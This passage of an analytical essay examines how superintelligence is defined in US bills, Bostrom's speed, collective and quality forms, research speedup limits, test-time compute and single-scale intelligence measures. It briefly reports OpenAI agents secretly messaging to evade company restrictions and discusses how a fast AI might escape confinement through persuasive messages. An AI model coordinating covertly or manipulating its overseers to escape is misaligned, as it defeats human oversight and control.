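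Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September 2026. Its definition uses nearly the same words as the Senate bill's second condition, but replaces "most" with "a broad range of" and drops the other two conditions. A system also counts if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Because either test is enough, a system that is only as good as people at a broad range of tasks is a superintelligence under this definition, even if it is harmless.

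That is a loose description of AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement. Since OpenAI's president thinks Astra is AGI, he would have trouble arguing that it falls outside the ban. The sponsors may not have intended this. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release issued the same day, Sanders's office described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence", without mentioning systems that match it. The bill itself appeared on 23 September, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also described its threshold as exceeding human cognitive ability. The summary's wording would ban a machine that matched people at everything without surpassing them at anything, but the press release's wording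 would not.

| Text | Level compared with people | Breadth | Is danger part of the definition? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No | A prohibition, if governments agree |
| Senate bill of 2025 | Equal or better | Most domains or tasks | Yes, it is required | Assessment and advice to Congress |
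| Sanders and Casar, summary | Equal or better | A broad range of domains or tasks | Sufficient but not required | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| The White House, order | None | None | No | A change of vocabulary |

The proposed ban carries the harshest penalty but has the loosest of the definitions that mention human ability. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems, estimate how close AI is to superintelligence, and prepare options for Congress that could include nationalisation. It would not punish anyone for building a superintelligence, so an unclear definition does limited harm there. The same flaw is serious in a criminal law, because American courts can strike down a statute too vague for people to know what it forbids. The ban has little chance in the current Congress, as Cappelletti notes, so no court is likely to rule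 on its wording soon.

Other official texts mention superintelligence only briefly or not at all. In a memo for a committee of state lawmakers, the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) lists it as the third stage of AI, after narrow and general AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not use the term. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a risk it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

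### Whether an inspector could tell before training

Suppose Hawley and Blumenthal's definition became the threshold for a ban, and an inspector visited a data centre a week before a large training run. She could count the chips, read the code, sample the training data and test the company's earlier models. She would have to decide whether the new system would be an artificial superintelligence.

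The first condition is the easiest. If the bill replaced "long stretches of time" with a figure, say two weeks, she could see how long earlier models work unaided and estimate how long the next one will. For the second, she would need a list of tasks and a human standard for each, and the bill provides neither. The third condition is so hedged that she could almost never rule it out. Any model that writes good software can *potentially* improve the software that runs it, and experts disagree about whether even existing systems could *plausibly* escape control. A system also counts if someone can easily modify it to qualify, so she would have to foresee what other people might do later.

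She could still answer confidently in some cases. If the company's last model already meets all three conditions, a larger one built the same way almost certainly will too. If the training run is tiny, the answer is almost certainly no. She would find it harder to answer for the first system to meet the conditions, which is the one a ban is meant to prevent.

The same bill contains another threshold that she could check. It applies its testing requirements to any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and fines developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

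*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the line. With 15 trillion tokens it needs 9 × 10²⁵, which is under. The inspector can check the company's plan against its hardware. If 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they reach 10²⁶ in about 58 days.

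This number substitutes for the definition, and nobody has shown that superintelligence begins there. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs a hundred times smaller. A developer who found a way to produce the same system with a tenth of the operations could also stay below the threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a replacement for the threshold, but Congress would first have to pass a resolution approving it, which may be slow compared with AI research.

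The Sanders–Casar bill relies more on examining what systems can do. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. An inspector can test a finished model for these much more easily than for superintelligence. But existing systems may already have some of them. Sanders's Senate office cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI exchanged secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this.

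Tests on a finished model can support a ban on deploying superintelligence, but they come too late to prevent its development. For that, an inspector could test the model at intervals during training and stop the training if the model came close to superintelligence. This would work if the relevant abilities grow gradually, but it could fail if they appear suddenly between tests.

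## Faster, more numerous or better thinking

The bills and company statements rarely distinguish a machine that thinks better than people from one that thinks equally well but much faster, or from a million ordinary machines working together. An inspector would have to test for each differently. Bostrom separated the three in his 2014 book, and people who argue about the risks still use his terms.

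### Three ways to exceed people

A speed superintelligence can do whatever a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki. The wiki's entry *collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many broad fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*.

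These definitions compare superintelligence with different things. A collective has to beat every existing organisation as well as every person, whereas a speed superintelligence only has to match a typical mind and think faster. A person of ordinary ability who thought a thousand times faster would qualify. This person might not be able to do the work of the best mathematicians, in which case a speed superintelligence need not be a superintelligence in the usual sense.

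Each form would be good at different things. *Superintelligence 5*, an instalment of the online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Collectives do best at work that divides into parts, and they can be slow to react. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can respond as fast as anyone, but the company's collective intelligence helps only through procedures written months earlier. A quality superintelligence would do things that people cannot do at all in practice.

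Bostrom thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. This assumes that extra time is enough for a fast mind of typical ability to make the necessary discoveries.

### Neurons, processors and copies

The usual argument for speed compares hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's figures. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million, 2.5 million times faster. Because neurons are so slow, anything the brain does in under a second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps, so the brain has to do many things at once.

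These ratios describe components, and a thought takes many component steps. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the speed of a language model on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Producing a token takes about 200 large matrix multiplications in a row, and each needs about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. Each token therefore takes 20 milliseconds, during which the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times. At that rate the model writes 50 tokens a second, or perhaps 20 words, while a person typing quickly writes about one. The model is therefore about 20 times as fast as a person at writing, far less than ten million times.

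Newer chips are faster, and engineers could build hardware specifically for speed. One commenter on the post calculates that dedicated circuits could run a model about a million times faster than a brain, using about 300,000 times the usual amount of silicon. The post's author doubts it, partly because signals would take too long to cross such a large machine. Developers can also make a model faster by removing layers, but its answers get worse. A machine can match the best humans while being slower than they are. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match top grandmasters only if they had vastly more time than the grandmasters.

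Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. Only two concern speed: faster input and output, and faster internal processing. Today's models can take in several books in seconds. Two more concern groups of AIs. Developers can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that synchronise every hour, so that each knows what any of them learned in the previous hour. The fifth advantage is a larger working memory, which might improve the quality of thought, since people can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once. The sixth is that an AI can move to a better computer.

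Of these, copying has the best support, because companies already run many copies of the same model. Effective computing power, which combines more and better hardware with more efficient software, has been growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued for another decade, Genewein and colleagues calculate, the number of AI instances that can run at once could grow by a factor larger than the world's population. They are less sure how much the copies would gain from working together. Human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and copies of one model may be too alike. Sharing experience also has limits, because a record of another agent's actions may not show enough about cause and effect for a learner to act well itself.

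### A year in 53 minutes

At 10,000 times human speed, a year of thought takes about 53 minutes. At a million times, it takes 32 seconds. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's description of a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. These figures are roughly consistent with that speed, since a ten-hour book would take 3.6 seconds and four years of work would take three and a half hours. Bostrom also says that such a mind could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is somewhat too long, because a one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes.

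The student in this example never has to wait for a library, a supervisor or a laboratory. Suppose that a fraction *w* of a project's original duration consists of waiting for the outside world, and that thinking becomes *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. As *s* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1/*w*.

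| Share of the project spent waiting | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | None |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.998 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 2 |

If a project takes a human five years, including one year of waiting, a thinker running at 10,000 times human speed would still need a year and three and a half hours. Making the thinker another hundred times faster would save less than three and a half hours.

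Some kinds of waiting are hard to avoid. Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to do without real observations. Building things also takes time, and even a purely digital researcher has to wait for computing experiments to finish. Some sceptics go further and hold that a mind gets good at solving problems only through long practice on real ones. If they are right, part of what looks like thinking time is also waiting.

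However, the formula assumes that the plan of work stays the same. A faster thinker could use the months spent waiting for results to design more informative experiments. It could also run five experiments at once that people would have run one after another, unless each depended on the result of the last. A better thinker might need only one of the five. Waiting for experiments therefore limits the gains from faster thinking more than the gains from better thinking.

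The amount of waiting matters most in AI research, because faster research could produce still faster researchers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. An ordinary company has 4,000 staff and a year to work. A slow one has a week and 800 staff, none of them better than today's median researcher. An automated one has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human, who each do 50 years of work in a year. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve very little. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who thinks so should also expect the automated company to achieve a great deal, unless there is some reason why human researchers happen to be just fast enough already.

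Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that the automated company would make progress about 20 times as fast as the ordinary one. They count 50 times as many researchers as only about three times as useful. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in the speed. In the formula, a 20-fold gain from thinking 50 times faster means that waiting takes up about 3% of the work, or a little more if the extra researchers help. Someone who puts the waiting share at 20% would expect a gain of less than fivefold. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that a shortage of computing power would hold progress back that much, since the amount used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has been useful at both the smallest and largest amounts. Nobody has measured the waiting share for a company like this.

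### Whether time can replace talent

If quality is just speed and memory, there are fewer kinds of superintelligence than Bostrom thought. The argument for this view starts from a basic result in computer science, that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper is a general-purpose computer. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a large language model takes between 10¹¹ and 10¹² arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second without sleep could produce the same token, but it would take between 3,000 and 30,000 years.

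This shows that a person could execute a better mind's program if somebody supplied it. A speeded-up person would still have an ordinary human mind and would have to discover the better program. Speed helps little with that search. If every chess position had 30 legal moves, examining every possibility one move deeper would take 30 times as much work, so a player who thought a million times faster could look only about four moves further, counting each side's moves separately. Much of what people mean by talent is knowing which possibilities to ignore. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in almost every field beyond toy problems, and that progress has come from learning what to ignore.

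The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge drew the same distinction before Bostrom. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity" and asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. Would a thousand years of dog life, he asked, add up to any human insight? Bostrom makes a similar comparison with other apes. The human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, a modest difference in hardware with enormous consequences. (Size alone can't explain it, since a sperm whale's brain is five times as big as ours.)

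A defender of the reduction can reply that people crossed a threshold that dogs and chimpanzees did not. A dog cannot follow a page of written instructions, however long it has, while a person can follow any instructions. If so, there may be nothing that a person with unlimited time and paper could not do, and so no gap above us like the one between us and other animals. But nobody has unlimited time. Paper stores what working memory cannot, but a person still looks at it a few chunks at a time and may never see the pattern. A mind running at 10,000 times normal speed would live through eighty years in under three days of outside time, after which somebody would have to replace or reset it, losing what it had learned. Vinge expected the fast mind he described to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

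Adding more people doesn't always improve a group's thinking. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. The game was hard for him, partly because many of the voters followed the advice of a few strong young players. Suppose that 30% of average players see the best move in a position and 50% prefer a tempting mistake. Ten voters will sometimes choose the best move, but ten thousand almost never will. The group does far better if it can recognise the best move once someone proposes it. If each player has a 1% chance of finding the move, at least one of 500 players will find it more than 99% of the time, but adding players doesn't help if none of them has any chance of finding it.

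The history of science doesn't settle how well having more scientists substitutes for genius. One participant in the reading group used four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. He blamed the way science is organised, and others replied that the early scientists had taken the easy discoveries, but the figures are consistent with both explanations.

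### The "super-equipped" argument

One critic of the word "superintelligence" would replace it with "super-equipped intelligence". The critic argues that the advantages people cite for future machines, such as faster processing, larger memory and instant sharing of knowledge, are all better equipment for the same kind of thinking, just as a crane lifts more than a person does but is still lifting. This argument rests on a theory that intelligence is resolving incoherence under constraint, and that there are exactly eight ways to do it. On this theory, a mind in which all eight are perfectly calibrated could become faster but not more intelligent in kind.

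Even if the theory is correct, it leaves room for quality superintelligence. A beginner and a grandmaster presumably use the same eight ways of thinking, but the grandmaster's are much better calibrated for chess. The critic admits that present systems fall short of perfect calibration and does not claim that people have reached it. A machine as far above the best humans in every field as a grandmaster is above a beginner would satisfy Bostrom's definition without a ninth way of thinking. The argument is some evidence against a wholly new kind of thinking, but it is weak evidence, because the main reason for ruling out a ninth way is that the critic can't imagine one.

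The critic also proposes testing whether a machine could, at least in principle, explain its result to a person with enough time and background. If it could not, the result might be noise, and in any case would not be intelligent. On this view, a mathematician whose proof no colleague can follow has failed to communicate a proof.

But "enough time" may be more than anyone has. Someone who reads thirty pages an hour, eight hours a day, 250 days a year for forty years gets through 2.4 million pages. An explanation ten times as long could exist in principle, but it would be useless to everyone alive. People can also tell a good result from noise without understanding it. A computer can check a proof line by line, a chess move can win, and a drug can cure patients before anyone knows why it works. Experts can learn some of what machines discover, as chess grandmasters have, but a move they could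 not learn would still win the game. The critic is right that outsiders have no reason to believe a result is intelligent if it can be neither explained nor checked. That limits what people could know about a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that one could not exist.

### An exchange rate between training and thinking

Experiments can test part of the claim that quality of thinking reduces to speed. Training a program for longer improves its judgement, and letting it think for longer gives it more time to use that judgement. If the claim is right, developers should always be able to make up for less training with more thinking time, or the reverse.

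In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training can substitute for thinking in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. On the 9 × 9 board, he then varied how many positions a version could examine before each move, from 1 to 512. With each tenfold increase in training, a program could reach the same standard by examining about one-fifteenth as many positions. At this rate, a program with around 200 times as much training would play as well examining one position per move as it previously did examining 512.

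So quality and thinking time were interchangeable in Hex, over that range. Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time, as if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number won. He had expected thinking to take much less computing power than training. He attributes the result to the fact that thinking only has to solve the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare for every position that might arise. But each version's performance levelled off as it got more time to think, and Hex on a small board is an easy case, because a single graphics card can reach perfect play in about three hours.

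Since then, developers have built language models that reason at length before they answer, and the exchange now matters commercially. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways of using the extra computation. A model can make many independent attempts, revise one attempt repeatedly, or set the length of its own reasoning. The first resembles collective superintelligence, and the other two are closer to speed superintelligence.

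Extra thinking can produce large gains. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several mental abilities, compared models at low and high thinking budgets. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 on the test's ability scale, which on the simplest reading would raise a 50% chance of solving a task to about 71%. Several other models gained between 0.6 and 0.9, about as much as the difference between two leading models. Between the low and medium budgets, extra thinking improved performance on spatial and intuitive tasks more than twice as much as on tasks about satisfying constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that a smaller model can beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems if it uses its thinking time well, though this depends on the task and the method.

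According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), extra attempts help a model of middling skill a lot, but a model that is too weak for the task mostly repeats its failures, and a very skilled one has little left to gain. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a related result from a simplified mathematical model, in which extra attempts are a better use of computing power than extra training only when the task is easy enough and a good judge chooses among the answers. The chess voters also had trouble choosing, and extra attempts are of little use to a group that can't pick out the right one.

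*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to raise a system's score in a competition of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem worked well, and the system averaged 39.3. Varying the prompts, the randomness and the mix of strategies did not raise that average, although the best entry scored at least 46.

When more thinking doesn't help, a model has not necessarily reached the limit of its ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that time limits, caps on the number of steps and poor handling of long records can produce the same flat curve. Together, the experiments suggest that time can replace quality when the right answer is already within a system's reach and something can recognise it. None shows that time could replace quality when the system has no chance of finding the answer,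 as in Vinge's example of the dog.

### Which form each risk claim needs

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, was written to support a book on the dangers of superintelligence. It suggests that being strongly superior to humans "on one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage. Whether it is enough depends on what the machine is supposed to do with that superiority.

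An AI would need only speed to act before anyone had time to stop it, provided it had access to something that responds equally fast, such as a computer network or a financial market. The "super-equipped" critic considers this the real danger. An AI with ordinary intelligence and badly set goals could do enormous damage if it controlled a power grid and made mistakes in milliseconds.

Escape from confinement is less straightforward. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. But five years for a prisoner are less than three minutes for the masters. If the masters took ten minutes to read a message and act on it, the prisoner would wait 19 years for the result. Speed gives the prisoner decades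 to plan each message, and an escape might still take only days of the masters' time. It doesn't guarantee that a persuasive message exists, though, and finding a very unlikely one could require better thinking, not just faster thinking.

Replacing workers en masse or attacking thousands of computer systems at once would require many copies of an AI system. Copies no better than a competent person would be enough if they were cheap. Genewein and colleagues think that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would probably amount to superintelligence by their definition. That is plausible for work that can be divided into parts or whose answers are easy to check, but their definition covers virtually all tasks, and some of those may be more like the chess vote.

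An intelligence explosion could begin even if AI researchers were no better than people, because being faster and more numerous would let them do far more research. It would continue only if waiting for results remained a small part of the work, or if the AIs became better at choosing experiments. Otherwise, the speedup would level off near 1/*w*, where *w* is the share of research time originally spent waiting.

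Quality of thinking matters most for the claim that a superintelligence would invent weapons or strategies that people could neither anticipate nor understand. Ordinary minds that were fast or numerous might invent some of the same things, but people could in principle follow each step and would have more warning wherever the work required physical experiments. This claim also has the least direct evidence. Companies already run fast systems in large numbers, but the machines known to be far better than the best humans, such as chess programs, are each better only in a narrow field.

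## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

Anyone who calls one mind's thinking better than another's, and not just faster, is ranking the two. Discussions of AI often assume that every mind has a place, at least roughly, on a line from less to more intelligent. Narrow AI comes first, then AGI at about the human level, then superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model. It describes the order of the stages, not the speed of progress, so people who expect an intelligence explosion can accept it too. Bostrom relied on it in 2014 when he placed the best AI of the day far below people "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", which assumes that the reasonable metrics agree.

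### Savant systems and jagged ability

Modern chatbots are hard to place on a single scale of intelligence because they far exceed people at some tasks but struggle with others that most adults find easy, such as counting. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls them savant systems. They are too versatile to be narrow AI, but their weaknesses keep them from being superintelligent.

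AI researchers call this kind of profile jagged. Willison (2026) quotes an example from Theo Browne, who tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Astra can delegate parts of a long job to many other AI agents and manage them well. But when Browne asked it to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds, it stopped work after two hours to ask him which of two cryptically named video files one of its own reviewers was writing to, which he had no way of knowing.

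Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to come before superintelligence may be caught off guard. Today's chatbots would have to get worse at many things to behave like a normal person on ordinary tasks. Even if intelligence did lie on a single line, a machine could pass the human level with a very different mix of skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a well-defined highest level.

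Some researchers expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", whose insights and errors are both unfamiliar. If so, one bizarre mistake is poor evidence that a system is unintelligent. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions. A high IQ test score is also poor evidence that a system is intelligent. Language models already score above the human average on these tests, but the tests were designed for humans, in whom puzzle-solving may go along with other abilities.

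### Choosing the weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using people as the standard for intelligence. They argue that the standard shifts, as it did after machines mastered chess, and that it is vague because nobody has settled how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. They also object that it centres on our own species. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and people cannot sense electric fields in water.

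The last complaint matters less for superintelligence than for AGI. Bostrom's definition refers to "domains of interest", which in practice means domains that interest people, and someone who fears losing to a machine at science or war has good reason to ignore echolocation. Vagueness is a more serious problem. Suppose a machine and the best human take tests of three skills, each marked out of 100.

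| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 99 | 95 | 40 | 78 | 85.6 |
| Best human | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The human has the higher average if the three tasks count equally. If the third task has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, the machine's average is 97 − 57*w*, which is higher than the human's whenever *w* is below about 0.3. Facts about the machine and the human don't determine whether *w* should be 0.2 or 0.33.

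The marking scheme is just as arbitrary. If the examiner adds 100 easy questions to the third test, and both candidates answer all of them correctly, the machine's score on that test rises to 70% and the human's to 90%. With equal weights, the machine now wins 88 to 83.3, although neither has learned anything. Someone might prefer a formula that penalizes serious weaknesses, such as the geometric mean, which gives the machine about 72 on the original scores, but that is also a choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for every plausible way of calculating an overall score, an equally plausible one will give a very different result.

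### Better at everything

Dominance means being better on every task compared. Suppose the machine's next version scores 99, 95 and 81. It beats the human on each task, so its average is higher under any weights, and giving both the same easy questions cannot change that. Conversely, a machine that is ahead under every possible weighting must be ahead on each task, because one possible weighting puts all the weight on that task.

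The difficulty of deciding how much weight to give each ability is therefore a good objection to the phrase "more intelligent overall", but only a weak one to "better at everything". I. J. Good's definition requires superintelligence to be better at everything, and Bostrom's "virtually all" comes close to that.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that savant systems are much more likely than superintelligence, because people will probably keep some advantages over machines built so differently from brains. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale. An uneven profile can also lie entirely above the human one. The machine that scores 99, 95 and 81 outscores the human even where it is weakest.

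Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Neither the first machine nor the human dominates the other, so by this standard neither is more intelligent. Dominance also gives no meaning to "twice as capable", which calculations about an intelligence explosion need.

### A score over all possible tasks

In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure that avoids picking tasks by including all of them. It treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is

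Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

- *π* is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses each action, given everything it has seen and done so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A chess opponent that pays 1 for a win would be one. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, as a number between 0 and 1. Later rewards usually count for less.
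- *K*(*μ*), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment.

The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives simpler ones higher probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Other agents can score higher in particular environments, but none can have a higher weighted average, because AIXI's initial probabilities use the same weights as the score.

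No computer can run AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require knowing which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Computers can approximate AIXI, however, and Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, therefore view intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the end. They add that brute-force approximations improve steadily only if computing power grows very rapidly.

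The formula's weights are partly arbitrary because they depend on program length, which varies with the language a program is written in. Theorists call this choice of language the reference machine. Suppose that a maze takes 3 bits to describe in one language and a card game takes 6, and that the lengths are swapped in another language. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) One agent earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and a second earns 0.3 and 0.8. In the first language, these two environments contribute 0.116 to the first agent's score and 0.050 to the second's. In the other language, they contribute 0.039 and 0.105, so the ranking reverses.

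For pure prediction, the choice of programming language matters little. An interpreter of fixed length can translate programs from one language to another, so changing the language adds only a limited number of errors, however long the predictor runs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts. For any policy, such as doing nothing, one can construct a language in which one of the most probable worlds behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but permanently stops giving reward once it deviates. Unless doing nothing looks almost worthless, an AIXI built on this language does nothing, because any other action seems too likely to end its reward. Since it never tries another action, it never learns that the reward would continue.

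An AIXI with a badly chosen language can therefore score close to the minimum when it is measured using another language. An agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum if the language used for the measurement is suitably chosen. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

These languages are contrived, and one could try to exclude them by allowing only languages with short translations to and from some standard language. But then somebody has to choose the standard, as Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also notes. The theorem shows that the mathematics cannot supply the neutral weighting that Chilson and Schwitzgebel say is missing. It doesn't show that sensible languages would ever rank two real systems differently, and nobody can check because the scores are uncomputable.

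Dominance is also useless for comparing agents if every possible task counts. Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent dominates another by doing at least as well in every environment and better in some. Suppose two agents act differently in some situation. One environment leads both agents to that situation, then rewards the first forever for its choice and never rewards the second. Another environment does the reverse. "Better at everything" therefore makes sense only for a limited list of tasks, such as those people care about.

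### One index from many tests

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single number is partly empirical. They say the number loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. If the machines that do best on one test also do best on the others, how the tests are weighted makes little difference to their ranking. Researchers largely find this pattern among language models.

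Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one scale. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all possible pairings. They assumed that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*)),

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α_b* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *α_b* is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and one a unit below scores 12%. A computer then searched for the values that came closest to all the known scores. The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided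 that enough others link them.

On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The single number explained an average of 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. It also predicted the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long people need for the same task, although the scale was built without that data. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

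Epoch AI, the research group where Ho works, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and draws on tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.55 in March 2026. Small gaps between scores mean little because their intervals can overlap, as they do for GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.07 (153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.22 (153.7 to 159.7).

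Ranking AI models with different tests hardly changes their order. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares Epoch's index with one built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. This is good evidence that two plausible measures can largely agree, at least for language models that take written tests.

Some of the correlation may come from pooling models of different ages. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, taller children know more words, because height and vocabulary both grow with age. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so test scores would correlate across several years of models even if the abilities had little to do with one another. Differences between models of a similar age are more informative, and Ho and colleagues found some. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted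 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, which he named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe AI capabilities. Their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and cover only a small part of economically useful work. The index also still depends on how benchmarks are weighted, since splitting one into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight. It omits speed and price, and what a score of 3 means in practice can be explained only by comparison with familiar models.

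The most important gap in these indexes, for arguments about superintelligence, is that they rank machines against other machines. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) uses the same kind of method to rank AI agents on research tasks in computer science, with Claude Opus 5.5 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Human code is the reference for each task, but it has no place on the scale because "its code cannot beat itself". Giving people a score would not be enough, because the formula assumes that the reasons one benchmark is harder than another are the same for everyone, and a person may easily do a task that every language model finds hard. Language models have similar designs and learn from similar text, which may be why one number describes them so well. One number may not describe a group that also includes people, chess programs and self-driving cars.

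### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick that needs no collection of benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data. Perplexity measures how good the model is at predicting. If it gives probability *p_i* to the token that actually comes at position *i* in a text of *n* tokens, then

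log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p_i*,

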